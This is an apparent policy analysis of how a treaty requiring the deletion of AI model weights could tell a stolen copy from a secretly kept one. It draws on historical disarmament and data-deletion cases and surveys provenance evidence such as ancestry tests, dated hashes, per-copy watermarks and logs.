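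Iraq's leaders panicked. The Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), which sets out what an American-led team found after the 2003 invasion, describes an order to destroy all hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours. When Mahmud Bilal, the scientist in charge, said this was impossible, a senior official told him to use the air force and the missile troops.

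Iraq admitted part of the secret destruction in March 1992 but hid the destruction of its biological weapons until 1995. It had no complete record to support either account, though it later gave inspectors documents on some of the weapons. An UNSCOM presentation published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008) quotes a 1997 letter in which Iraq said nobody had kept records at the time because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody". Iraq had also planted and moved pieces of wreckage at some of the sites. UNSCOM (1999) listed incomplete declarations, the concealment of weapons and the secret destruction as the three Iraqi actions that had harmed its work.

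The missiles were the easiest part to check. Inspectors dug up the wreckage, read the serial numbers and compared them with a list from the country that had sold Iraq the missiles. By 1997 they had accounted for 817 of the 819 operational Scuds that Iraq had imported, according to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006). (UNMOVIC was UNSCOM's successor.)

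Outside evidence also exposed false details in Iraq's story. Iraq produced a document as evidence that it had destroyed 15 special warheads at Nibai on July 9, 1991, but an aerial photograph from that day showed no warheads or destruction there. Iraq also gave the wrong date for destroying some missile launchers, and for six years it coached its witnesses to support the story.

Biological agents carry no serial numbers that inspectors can check. Iraq had built its main biological weapons factory, Al Hakam, without foreign contractors. UN inspectors visited in September 1991, found it odd and took samples, which a laboratory reported as negative. Other governments passed on tips about suspected biological sites, but Al Hakam was not among them, and UNMOVIC found that none of the sites inspectors visited on those tips had been part of Iraq's biological weapons programme.

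Inspectors had more success when they compared the growth medium (food for bacteria) that Iraq had imported with the uses it could explain. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents in bulk. A month later Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected. Iraq then admitted more, including that it had filled 157 aerial bombs with biological agents. By March 2003 inspectors had verified the remains of 128 of them.

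Even a full count of the bombs would not have accounted for the seed stocks, the small cultures from which Iraq grew its bacteria. Iraq said it had imported 103 vials of reference strains and used 13, and it handed over the other 90 unopened. UNMOVIC considered it virtually impossible to account for everything grown from the 13 opened vials, because a single vial can yield large amounts and Iraq could have spread the cultures around the country.

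In 2003 the American secretary of state cited Iraq's missing anthrax in arguing for war. "This is evidence, not conjecture," he said of the gap in Iraq's accounts (Fox News, 2015). Iraqi scientists later told investigators that they had stored anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces, deactivated it with chemicals, and dumped it on land surrounded by the barracks of his special guard. The Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents* says they left this out of Iraq's declarations mainly because they feared what the regime would do if it found out. Because of the omission, the UN could not accept Iraq's account.

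The Survey Group judged in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Its head, Charles Duelfer, told the US Senate he judged that "retained stocks do not exist", RFE/RL reported. That judgement is probably right, but the evidence for it had gaps. The group called its heavy reliance on Bilal's account a weakness in its analysis, and its technical experts had fully examined less than a quarter of one percent of more than 10,000 weapons caches. It never established what had happened to 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent. Most officials said the shells had burned in an accident, but one said Iraq had kept them for future use.

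In 2004 the group recovered dozens of chemical munitions, including a sarin shell that insurgents had tried to use as a bomb, and judged that they came from stocks made before 1991. Iraq's own officials had lost track of some material, including ten tons of an ingredient for mustard agent that they destroyed only after somebody remembered it a month later. A forgotten checkpoint of an AI model could easily cause the same trouble.

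Weights are more like Iraq's anthrax than its Scuds, because no seller has a list of the copies, a deleted file leaves no wreckage to dig up, and one surviving copy is enough to make more. A government that found an undeclared checkpoint a week after the deadline and quietly erased it would be in much the same position as Iraq, because it would have destroyed its only evidence that it had done what the treaty required.

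### The CIA's shellfish toxin

A government may also wrongly believe that it has destroyed everything. President Nixon ordered the destruction of American biological weapons in November 1969 and extended the order to toxins in February 1970. The CIA had a stock of such agents at Fort Detrick, an Army laboratory in Maryland. Richard Helms, then the CIA's director, and his deputy for covert operations later recalled giving clear instructions for the Army to destroy the stock.

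On May 20, 1975, searchers found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a little-used storeroom in a CIA building. In his Senate testimony, *Statement by W. E. Colby Director of Central Intelligence*, Colby (1975) said that a middle-ranking officer had moved the toxin from Fort Detrick to the CIA's laboratory in 1970. The officer thought it made no sense to destroy something so costly and difficult to isolate, especially with no future source. He and the project officer both said they had told nobody, including their immediate superior. When his chief later told him to have Fort Detrick destroy the CIA's materials, he passed on the message but left out the toxin, which the CIA already had.

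In April 1975 a CIA officer who wasn't directly involved in the project came forward, because Colby had repeatedly asked staff to report questionable past activities. No outside inspector had any part in the discovery. People who knew the project had the impression that the Army had destroyed the stock, but the CIA then looked for proof and found none. Secrecy made proof harder to find, because only two or three CIA officers at a time had access to the work at Fort Detrick, and they wrote very little down.

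The CIA told the White House and Congress, and a Senate committee under Frank Church held public hearings that September. Witnesses disagreed about the orders. Nathan Gordon, the former head of the CIA's chemistry branch, told the Church Committee that nobody had told him the director or his deputy wanted the CIA's stock destroyed. He also said he had accepted 5 grams of toxin, less than half of what the searchers found. Helms called the episode "an aberration", according to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*. In his opening statement, published in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), Church said that CIA employees had apparently disobeyed the president's direct orders.

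The excuse that a rogue employee was responsible seems to have been true in this case. When the United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, its leaders could have sworn in good faith that the CIA's toxin was gone. If a foreign government had discovered the toxin in 1973, it would have had good reason to think Washington was lying.

An engineer might reason about a model as this officer reasoned about his toxin, since a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and a treaty would forbid anyone to train another. A model would also be easier to keep than the toxin. But the CIA could search the storeroom, which measured about 8 by 10 feet, list its contents and know that no toxin was missing from the bottles it had found. Searchers who find a hidden model file still have to ask who copied it.

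### Why have the official smallpox stocks survived?

The last official stocks of smallpox virus are in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Both countries have kept their stocks past every date set for destroying them, partly because someone else might have the virus too. This is the closest precedent for asking a genuine victim of theft to delete a model that the thief may still have.

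In 1990 an advisory committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended destroying both stocks of smallpox virus by the end of 1993, according to Chatham House's *Smallpox* (2011). Critics objected that hidden or forgotten samples might bring the disease back. The committee reviewed the question in 1994 and unanimously confirmed its advice. In the early 1990s, according to Tucker's *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* (2009), governments began to worry that a few countries had secretly kept the virus for use as a weapon.

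By January 1999 the experts no longer agreed on destroying the smallpox stocks. According to a WHO document, five members of a nine-member committee wanted to destroy them by that June, two favoured eventual destruction with a review after five years, and two wanted to keep them. The WHO approved a research programme on the live virus the same year.

The National Academies' *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) reports that supporters of destruction accepted that destroying the official stocks would not guarantee that the virus was gone, but thought that keeping it was the greater risk. The American government drew the opposite conclusion. According to Scientific American's *World Health Organization to Decide Fate of Smallpox Stocks*, Nils Daulaire, who led the American delegation to a later WHO meeting, said there were strong reasons to suspect that the virus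 existed outside the two laboratories. "As long as that possibility exists", he argued, the world was safer with new countermeasures. He added that the United States was still committed to destroying its stock eventually.

Nobody has been able to test the claim that hidden stocks of smallpox virus exist. In Infection Control Today's *Should the U.S. and Russia Destroy Their Stocks of Smallpox Virus?*, the American health official John Agwunobi says that clandestine stocks almost certainly exist. His opponent, Hammond, sees no credible evidence that any terrorist group has the virus, and says that terrorists would have to break into one of the official laboratories to get it. If he is right about that, the stocks that governments keep as protection against a theft would also be the target of one.

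Daulaire's argument would apply indefinitely, because no search could rule the possibility out. If governments accepted the same reasoning about AI, no state that suspected a theft would ever have to delete its model. The argument would be most persuasive for a model that could help defenders, for instance by finding security flaws before a thief used the stolen copy to exploit them.

But the smallpox case differs from the AI case in two important ways. The official smallpox stocks are declared and authorised by the WHO, so they resemble a model in escrow more than a kept copy. The 1990 plan also called for scientists to record the DNA sequences of representative strains before anyone destroyed the virus, so that some of the knowledge would survive. That compromise isn't available for AI, because a model's weights are already recorded information, and keeping the record means keeping the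 model.

### Russia turns down an excuse

On March 4, 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of military nerve agent that Russia had developed. Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament there were only two plausible explanations. Either the Russian state had carried out the attack, or it had lost control of its nerve agent and let others obtain it.

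On March 12 Britain put both possibilities to the Russian ambassador and asked Russia to disclose its programme to the international chemical weapons watchdog. This in effect offered Russia a theft claim, but Russia didn't take it. A Russian spokeswoman called May's statement "a circus show in the British parliament", DW reported, and the Foreign Ministry said that British politicians and media were using the attack to discredit Russia before it hosted the football World Cup.

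Later that month, Theresa May told MPs that Russia had given no explanation to suggest it had lost control of the agent, and that there was "no other plausible explanation" than that Russia was responsible, according to the UK government record.

Russia's silence was weaker evidence than May implied. Admitting that it had lost some Novichok would have meant admitting to an undeclared chemical weapons programme, so Russia might have refused to answer even if a thief had taken the poison. The police found better evidence, and in September Britain announced that it had identified two suspects, who used the names Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov, according to UK Parliament's *Prime Minister provides update on Salisbury incident* (2018). May said that both were officers of Russian military intelligence. Russia has continued to deny responsibility.

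The poison's chemistry pointed to the country that had developed it, much as matching weights would point to a model's developer. Connecting the attack to particular people took detective work.

A party to a deletion treaty would probably welcome the excuse that Russia turned down. It would already have declared the model and would have possessed it lawfully until the deadline, so it could claim a theft without confessing to a secret programme. (Whether a state should answer for a weapon it has lost is a separate legal question.)

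### Iran's imported particles

Iran also gave an innocent explanation for what inspectors had found, but another country supplied the evidence to test it. In the early 2000s the IAEA took samples at places where Iran had made, used or stored parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The samples contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that didn't match anything Iran had declared. According to the IAEA, Iran said it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2% with centrifuges and that the particles had arrived on imported parts.

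The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Criticizes Iran Cooperation* lists secret enrichment experiments and hidden nuclear material among the alternative explanations for the traces of highly enriched uranium. Such uranium can fuel a bomb, and the traces were central to American claims that Iran wanted one.

Iran's explanation was unusually easy to test, because uranium from different plants differs measurably in its mix of isotopes. If the particles had come from abroad, similar ones should still be on other equipment from the same supplier, Pakistan. IAEA inspectors took samples at several locations there, and the agency's director reported in November 2004 that the evidence so far tended "on balance" to support Iran. The inspectors then wanted to examine old centrifuge parts, but in March 2005 Pakistan's president said he hadn't decided whether to allow it. On May 21 the agency received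 a set of parts from another member state and expected the tests to take about two months (Goldschmidt (2005)).

The results largely supported Iran. *UN Agency Findings Support Iranian Claims on Uranium* (Arab News, 2005) reports that an anonymous senior Western diplomat said that August that the tests had traced the highly enriched uranium to imported equipment. Nuclear Engineering International described the match with the Pakistani parts as definitive but the results for low-enriched uranium as less clear. Early the following year, the agency was still looking for the source of the low-enriched particles and of some highly enriched ones (IAEA, 2006).

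Iran's explanation for most of the alarming particles was therefore true, but that did not make the rest of its account complete. In November 2007 the IAEA said it still could not draw conclusions about the original nature of parts of the programme. Similarly, under a deletion treaty, proof of a theft would not show that the rest of an account was complete.

Weights would be harder to test. Unlike a centrifuge part, which picks up dust, an exact copy of a file doesn't pick up traces of the computers it has passed through. If a government says that a rival stole its model, the evidence for comparison is also on the rival's computers. Pakistan let inspectors have the centrifuge parts, though slowly, but the rival would have every reason to refuse access.

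### The Guardian's hard drives

In July 2013, British officials watched three journalists destroy a set of secret files, though everyone involved knew that other copies existed. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked the files, and The Guardian was publishing stories based on them. The British government threatened legal action that could have stopped the newspaper's reporting. A senior official told the editor, Alan Rusbridger, "We can do this nicely or we can go to law," according to Poynter's *Watch The Guardian destroy hard drives with Snowden files* (2014).

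Rusbridger told officials that the paper was already reporting and editing most of the NSA stories in New York and that Glenn Greenwald, the reporter who had received the files, lived in Brazil. Reason's *U.K. Intelligence Destroyed Newspaper's Hard Drives, Says The Guardian's Editor* quotes Rusbridger's account, in which the official he spoke to was "unmoved".

The Irish Times' *Guardian reveals how it destroyed NSA, GCHQ files* recounts that on Saturday, July 20, Guardian journalists went to the basement of the newspaper's London offices with angle grinders and drills. Technicians from GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, supervised. They wanted nothing readable left, and The Intercept (2015) describes a demand to completely destroy the computers' memory.

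This destroyed those particular drives about as thoroughly as an inspection can. It had no effect on the copies in Brazil and the United States, and Rusbridger called it a "peculiarly pointless piece of symbolism", DW's *Muzzling the press* reports. American officials were still pleased. The day before, a senior NSA official had emailed colleagues about the planned destruction, ending with "Good news, at least on this front", according to WGBH's *U.S. Had Heads Up Over Destruction of Guardian Hard Drives* (2014).

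Rusbridger was right that the files survived, but the destruction may not have been "pointless". A thief could steal any copy, and after that Saturday there was at least one fewer. Supervised destruction of a model's declared copies would also leave fewer for a thief to steal.

The Guardian dispute was unusual because the newspaper volunteered that there were other copies of the files it destroyed, which a state hiding a copy of its model would not do.

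### Facebook takes a company's word

Facebook had much weaker evidence than a supervised destruction when it accepted that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had deleted Facebook users' data. In 2014 and 2015 the firm paid an academic researcher to collect Facebook data and turn it into personality scores for about 30 million Americans. SEC (2019), a complaint by the American financial regulator, says that he also sold the firm a substantial quantity of the underlying data. Facebook's rules forbade this.

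The Guardian revealed the arrangement on December 11, 2015. Facebook told the researcher and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data, accepted their assurances that they had, and didn't inspect their computers. It suspended Cambridge Analytica only on March 16, 2018, after hearing that some of the data might still exist. The story became a worldwide scandal the next day. Both dates appear in the list of documents in a case before the US Supreme Court (2024).

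Facebook kept quiet in the meantime. The SEC alleged that for more than two years Facebook told investors that somebody might misuse its data, though it knew somebody already had. When reporters asked about its investigation in 2017, Facebook falsely said it had found no evidence of wrongdoing. According to the SEC, Facebook paid $100 million to settle the case. A developer whose weights had been stolen might be just as reluctant to tell its investors or its government about the theft.

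Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had more power to investigate. It had opened an investigation into the political use of personal data in 2017, and ICO (2020) is its closing letter to Parliament. Computer Weekly's *ICO wraps up Cambridge Analytica investigation* reports that investigators found data in various places with little sign of effective security, and learned that people under investigation had shared it through personal Gmail accounts. Near the end, Cambridge Analytica and its parent company planned to move their data abroad, out of the regulator's reach, but ran out of time.

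With data scattered like that, an honest manager at Cambridge Analytica could hardly have known whether the company had deleted everything. The regulator had no perfect solution either. It finished its investigation by collecting more assurances, requiring the people it had contacted to certify that they had deleted the data they held.

Deleting the original Facebook data would not have removed the personality scores the researcher had already derived from it. Compressed and retrained versions of a model create the same problem for a deletion clause. Stray fragments matter less for weights, though, because a quarter of a model's weights would probably be useless without the rest, while a quarter of the Facebook records would still have been useful to a campaign.

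### Which claims could outsiders test?

| Case | What somebody claimed | Outside evidence | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's missiles | Iraq had destroyed them in 1991 | Seller's serial numbers, aerial photographs | Inspectors accounted for all but two |
| Iraq's anthrax | Iraq had destroyed it in 1991 | Import records, soil samples | Doubts lasted until after the 2003 invasion |
| CIA toxin | The Army had destroyed the stock | None | An insider's report led to a search |
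| Smallpox | Others may have hidden stocks | None that could settle it | Both official stocks survived |
| Salisbury | Russia denied any part in the attack | Type of poison, police work | Britain named two suspects |
| Iran's uranium | The particles came on imported parts | Parts from the supplier country | Tests supported most of the claim |
| Guardian files | The London drives were beyond recovery | Officials watched the destruction | Copies abroad survived |
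| Cambridge Analytica | The firm had deleted the data | None until regulators investigated | Regulators found data in many places |

Outsiders could test a claim when someone other than the claimant had evidence to compare it with. The country that sold Iraq its missiles had the serial numbers, and Pakistan had the centrifuge parts. These comparisons helped claimants as well as hurt them, since they confirmed most of what Iraq said about its missiles and what Iran said about its particles.

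Every claim that passed such a test was about particular objects. Nobody ever showed that no anthrax culture or smallpox sample remained anywhere. Outsiders can in principle test a theft claim, because it is about a particular event, but they cannot test the claim "We have no other copy."

Iraq is the clearest case of other governments disbelieving a government that was largely telling the truth, and their disbelief contributed to a war. Iran was also right about most of its particles, which American officials treated as evidence of a weapons programme. But Iraq had earlier lied for years about the weapons it later said it had destroyed, and Iran had long concealed its enrichment work. None of the seven cases involves a completely candid party that nobody believed, so they offer little guide to how governments would treat an honest victim with a clean record.

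These cases can't show how often parties cheat. They were chosen because each resembles some part of the problem, and they are not a random sample of all the times a state or company has promised to destroy something. The list also leaves out every party that kept a banned item and was never caught, and the many that kept their promise and gave nobody a reason to write about it.

Delays in learning the truth may matter more for AI than they did in most of these disputes. British police took six months to name suspects in the Salisbury case. The IAEA took about two years to trace Iran's highly enriched particles, the CIA's toxin stayed hidden for five years, and the Survey Group's report came thirteen years after Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons. In late 2026, open models trail the best closed ones by months. At that pace, even an investigation as short as Salisbury's would have taken up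 much of the time in which a stolen or kept model was worth having.

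## Can evidence tell a stolen copy from a kept one?

Suppose a banned model is found on rented servers abroad, and its former owner says hackers took it in April, three months before the deletion deadline. Investigators can often confirm that the file is the banned model or a later version of it, but finding out how it got there is much harder. A kept copy and a stolen one can be identical, so the evidence has to come mostly from outside the file.

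### How far should evidence change anyone's mind?

Evidence helps to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than the other. In the earlier example with common theft, once a model surfaced, there was a 30% chance that the party had kept a copy, or odds of 3 to 7. Evidence that is ten times more likely if the party kept a copy raises that chance to about 81% (odds of 30 to 7), while evidence that is ten times more likely if the party is an honest victim lowers it to about 4% (odds of 3 to 70).

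Evidence of a break-in is much less useful if some parties fake it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a party reporting a theft secretly kept a copy, and investigators find traces of a break-in for 80% of honest victims but only 8% of parties that kept a copy. Finding traces then lowers the chance that this party kept a copy to 4%. But if half of the parties that kept a copy plant convincing traces, investigators find traces for 54% of all such parties, and the chance falls only to 22%.

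Independent findings can add up. Two of them, each ten times more likely if the party kept a copy, would raise the 30% to about 98%. But two findings from the same doctored server might be no stronger evidence than one.

No published study appears to compare the kinds of evidence that could show where a surfaced model came from, so this table is based on how each kind works.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who controls it | How a cheat could fake it |
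|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | The earliest date the copy could have left | The owner | Keep an old version that fits the story |
| Lodged hashes | Which exact files existed by a given date | Whoever runs the register | Leave some files off the register |
| Per-copy marks | Which site or recipient had the copy | Usually the owner | Put another site's mark on the kept copy |
| Access and network logs | Who opened the files and how much data left | The owner and outside network companies | Edit the logs or stage a break-in |
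| Traces on the holder's machines | When the file arrived and from where | The holder, or whoever seizes the machines | Reset clocks and plant files |
| Intelligence and witnesses | Whether somebody ordered or hid a copy | Spy agencies and the witnesses | Forge documents and coach witnesses |

### Testing whether one model descends from another

Most research on tracing models is about ancestry. A thief may compress a stolen model or train it further, and investigators then need to know whether the altered file descends from the banned one.

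*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares two models' weights to test whether they were trained independently. Before training, a developer fills a network with random numbers. The order of the network's internal units doesn't affect what the model does, so chance decides which unit ends up where. Similar units therefore tend to be in the same positions in a model and its descendant, but match only by chance in two separately trained models. The test pairs each unit with the most similar unit in the other model and measures how well their positions agree. It then calculates the probability that two unrelated models would agree that well by chance.

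Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design for shared ancestry. They identified all 69 related pairs, including pairs in which one model had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. An evader can defeat this test by shuffling a model's units, so they built a second test that withstands shuffling. The second test still detected ancestry after they retrained individual layers from scratch, but it has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms.

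A deletion clause makes such comparisons difficult, because after the deadline nobody may lawfully have the original weights. One alternative is to use the owner's training records. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the fact that models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If a suspect model predicts the owner's later training examples better than the earlier ones, it probably descends from the owner's model. They tested more than 40 further-trained models, and in all but six cases the odds of the pattern arising by chance were about one in 100 million or less. The test needs an accurate record of the order of the training data, and a party that wanted to disown the model could claim to have lost that record.

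Inspectors might also keep a small summary of the weights. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) reduces each block of weights to one number measuring its overall size, then compares the pattern of these numbers across layers. On more than 110 pairs of models, the method separated unrelated models from members of the same series more clearly than three earlier methods. Nobody could rebuild a model from a few hundred such numbers, so a treaty could probably let inspectors keep them after deletion.

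Tests that rely only on a model's answers are less exact. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the most likely next words of 32 models on 250 prompts. The average similarity was 0.48 between models trained on identical data but sharing no weights, and only 0.39 between fine-tuned models and their originals. For five models with a known parent, the parent was always among the two best matches but came first only once. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) picked the right parent 74% of the time from the probabilities that models assign to known text, but it assumed that the investigator has every model in the family and knows every task used to train them.

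Someone who wants to hide a model's ancestry will disguise it more than ordinary further training would. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that defeated ten recent identification schemes while keeping the models useful. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) argues that existing methods also become unreliable when training continues on very different data. Finding a match is therefore much stronger evidence that two models are related than failing to find one is that they are unrelated.

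Even a perfect ancestry test cannot show who held a copy or how they got it, because a kept copy and a stolen copy have the same ancestor.

### The Mistral leak

The Mistral leak of January 2024 shows the difference between a model's ancestry and its custody. VentureBeat reports that a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face on about January 28, and that somebody linked to it on 4chan the same day. The model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and came close to GPT-4, then the leader, on one test. Some people guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized" (quantizing compresses a model). They wondered whether an employee, a customer or Mistral itself had leaked it, since the company often released models without announcement.

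Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, replied on X on January 31, according to TechBriefly (2024). He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The file, he said, was a quantized and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had distributed quite openly. Mistral had retrained it from Meta's Llama 2 to start work quickly with a few customers. Mensch also appears to have commented under the Hugging Face post, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution" but not asking them to remove the model.

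Zhu and colleagues later tested the leaked model and linked it to Llama 2 so strongly that the probability of a coincidence was too small for the computer to represent. Two other models of the same design showed no such link. The result supports Mensch's account of how Mistral made the model, but it doesn't show who leaked it. A Mistral employee, a customer's employee or Mistral's own marketing department could have posted the same file.

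The watermark could have shown which customer's copy leaked, but Mensch didn't say that it had. If every customer's copy had the same watermark, it would show only that the model was Mistral's. *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025) makes the same point about shared models and proposes a distinct mark for each recipient. Mistral may have used such marks, or it may have found the culprit by asking its customers.

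Mensch's explanation is probably true, since it was mildly embarrassing and Mistral had little to gain by inventing it. But a treaty party could make the same statement to avoid sanctions, so other governments would want to see the watermark and the customer's records.

### What can a date prove?

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the whole code, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same code. A party could therefore give an outside body the hash of each saved version without handing over the model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a related tool, the cryptographic commitment, which ties a company to one model while revealing nothing about it.

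Hashing is fast. *Verde* (2025) reports that hashing a model with 8 billion weights, along with the extra data that training requires, took about 15 seconds. At that speed, hashing a one-terabyte file would take less than three minutes.

Dated hashes can refute a theft claim but can't confirm one. Suppose the party says that thieves copied the weights on April 10. If the file that surfaced matches a version the party first saved on May 2, the April theft can't explain it. If the file matches a version from April 8, the theft could explain it, but the party could equally have kept that version itself.

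A careful cheat would keep a version of the model that fits its theft story. But the finished model is usually the one most worth keeping, and a party that keeps it has to claim the theft happened between the day it finished the model and the deletion deadline. If that period was six weeks, investigators would have six weeks of records to examine instead of several years.

Further training changes the hash, so investigators would need another way to place the file among the known versions. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng et al., 2026) describes a method that can often tell which of two related models came first by comparing both with a third. Models fine-tuned separately from one parent tend to move away from it in different directions, but from any one of these children, the parent and a sibling lie in roughly similar directions. On 176 models from 16 families, the method identified the parent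 correctly in 95.3% of decisions, and it put all five test chains of successive versions in the right order. That is accurate enough to guide an investigation, but about one error in 21 decisions is too many for the result alone to justify sanctions. The method also needs the weights of other versions, which would be available under escrow but not after complete deletion.

A register of hashes helps only if the party lists its files honestly. A party that saved 461 versions could lodge 460 hashes and keep the remaining version. Researchers are working on ways to make such omissions harder by recording versions during training:

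- Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, create a signed record that links each step of training to the one before, and check it by repeating random steps. They assume that the trainer may be dishonest. Their largest reference run had about 2 billion weights and took at most 19% longer with the record than without it.
- *SciCheck* (2026) puts hashes of saved versions on a public ledger and chooses which parts of the training to repeat only afterwards, so that a cheat can't prepare for the check.
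- *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that individual chips could sign hashes of the weights in their memory. It estimates that this would take one to five years to develop.

These records would show which versions had existed, but not how many copies of each. One copy and fifty copies have the same hash.

### Marks that differ from copy to copy

An owner could make its copies distinguishable by hiding a different mark in the weights of each one. Suppose a laboratory stores marked copies of its model at three sites and reports a break-in at the northern site. If a copy surfaces with the southern site's mark, the reported break-in can't explain the leak.

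Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) built marks of this kind in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. Their method works on models that send each piece of text to a few of many specialised components, called experts. The owner trains a set of small weight changes once, then merges a different combination into each copy. Secret phrases then cause the model to use particular experts, and the pattern of experts used gives the copy's code.

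In tests on five models, Liu and colleagues always identified the recipient from the weights, even with 10,000 recipients. From a model's written answers alone, they fully recovered 234 of 240 codes. The marked models kept about 97% of their accuracy on ordinary tasks.

The marks were hard to remove, though it may be possible. Liu and colleagues could still read at least 98% of the code after further training, but that training lasted only 300 steps of two examples each, and a state with a data centre could train for far longer.

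A thief with several copies can also average them to weaken the marks. *BlackCATT* (2026) calls standard marks inherently vulnerable to such collusion. With the standard settings and 100 recipients, Liu and colleagues could still identify every contributor to a blend of up to 20 copies. With 10,000 recipients, the limit was five copies. A laboratory with a handful of storage sites would be closer to the 100-recipient case.

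The worse problem for a treaty is that the owner holds the unmarked model and the full set of marks. Liu and colleagues designed their marks to help an honest company catch a dishonest customer, but inspectors have to consider that the owner may be cheating. The owner could put the northern site's mark on its hidden copy and then report a break-in at that site.

Pfitzmann and Waidner explain in *Anonymous Fingerprinting* that a mark identifying a buyer's copy can't ordinarily convince a third party of the buyer's guilt, because the seller could have made the marked copy itself. In the alternative they describe, the buyer contributes a secret and the seller never sees the finished copy. If that copy turns up, the seller can extract proof of the buyer's guilt that the seller couldn't have fabricated.

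An escrow clause could adapt this idea. The custodian would contribute a secret when the party deposited its model, so that only the custodian had the marked file. If a copy surfaced with that mark, it would almost certainly have come from the vault, while an unmarked copy would probably have come from somewhere else, perhaps from a theft before the deposit. Pfitzmann and Waidner had pictures and articles in mind, though, and considered their methods mainly a proof that such schemes could exist. A mark can show whose copy leaked but not whether the holder lost it or gave it away, so a court would still have to ask, as they note, whether somebody had stolen the item from an honest buyer.

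### Logs, machines and people

Access logs may show who opened the weights, and network logs may show how much data left the building. The owner holds most of these logs, so a cheating owner can edit them. Records from an outside network company are more trustworthy. If these show 900 gigabytes leaving the laboratory on the night of April 10, something large was probably sent out. But encryption would hide what it was, and the owner's staff might have sent it. Tracing where the data went may not help much either, because states have what Lohn calls "deniable networks" for their attacks. The lack of any recorded transfer is also weak evidence against theft, since a thief could have carried the weights out on a drive.

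Logs would be most damaging to a cheat if they showed the weights loading onto its own chips after the deadline, because an earlier break-in could not explain that.

The machines where the model surfaced may hold better evidence than the file itself, which, unlike Iran's centrifuge parts, carries no traces of its journey. A server may record when the file arrived and which account uploaded it. If the server also holds emails and passwords from the laboratory, a break-in becomes more likely, because a government lending its model to an ally has no reason to send them. Finding software there that the owner wrote after the deadline would suggest that someone on the owner's side was still helping.

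A cheat can plant emails and reset clocks, but the billing records of the company that rented out the server are harder to change. Investigators can also expect more cooperation from such a company than from a hostile state.

Witnesses can provide direct knowledge that somebody kept a copy, which technical evidence often can't. An engineer might say that he copied the weights onto a drive because his director told him to. But he might be lying for money or asylum, or a rival government might have coached him. His account would be more convincing if he gave details that outsiders could check, such as the hash of an unreleased version, if the party had secretly lodged that hash with inspectors.

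Intercepted messages can be equally direct evidence, if the agency that has them is willing to expose its source. Denials are much weaker evidence than admissions, because if only four people know about a hidden drive, 200 other employees can honestly say they have never heard of it.

### When the party was robbed and also kept a copy

A robbed party may also have kept an identical copy, and evidence of a theft misleads anyone who forgets this. Suspicion that a party kept a copy falls from 30% to 4% only if the evidence is ten times as likely for an honest victim as for a party that kept one. A break-in leaves the same traces whether or not the victim kept a copy, so evidence of a theft lowers suspicion much less.

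If keeping and theft are independent, the earlier example gives these chances that the party kept a copy.

| What investigators know | Chance that the party kept a copy |
|---|---|
| The model has surfaced | 30% |
| They also have evidence ten times likelier if there was a theft | 16% |
| There was certainly a theft | 14% |
| The surfaced file is certainly the thief's copy | 10% |

Proof of a theft rules out the possibility that the party invented it, but the party could still have been robbed and secretly kept a copy. Proof that the surfaced file is the thief's own copy returns the chance that the party kept one to 10%, where it stood before anything surfaced. That evidence can't lower the chance further, because finding a thief's copy doesn't show whether the party deleted its own. If being robbed makes governments more likely to keep their models, the chance would stay above 10%.

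Investigators need evidence about the deletion itself to lower the probability further. If a search with a 50% chance of finding a kept copy found nothing, the 10% would fall to about 5%.

A party that has suffered a proven theft can disguise a kept copy by keeping exactly the version the thief took, with the same mark. If that copy surfaces years later, its version, hash and mark will all match the stolen one, and investigators will have good reason to think the thief passed the model on. Their best chance of catching the party is to find the copy on its machines, or to find one of the people who put it there.

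## Which treaty rules would weaken the excuse?

Evidence will often leave some doubt about where a surfaced model came from. Negotiators can decide in advance which party that doubt should count against. If they don't, general international law applies, and the result depends largely on the wording of the deletion clause.

### If the treaty doesn't mention theft

If the clause requires each party to erase every copy it holds, an honest victim of theft has complied and needs no excuse. A party that kept a copy is in breach whether or not a thief took another, because the theft didn't stop it from erasing its own files. Under this wording, theft matters only as an explanation for the copy that surfaced.

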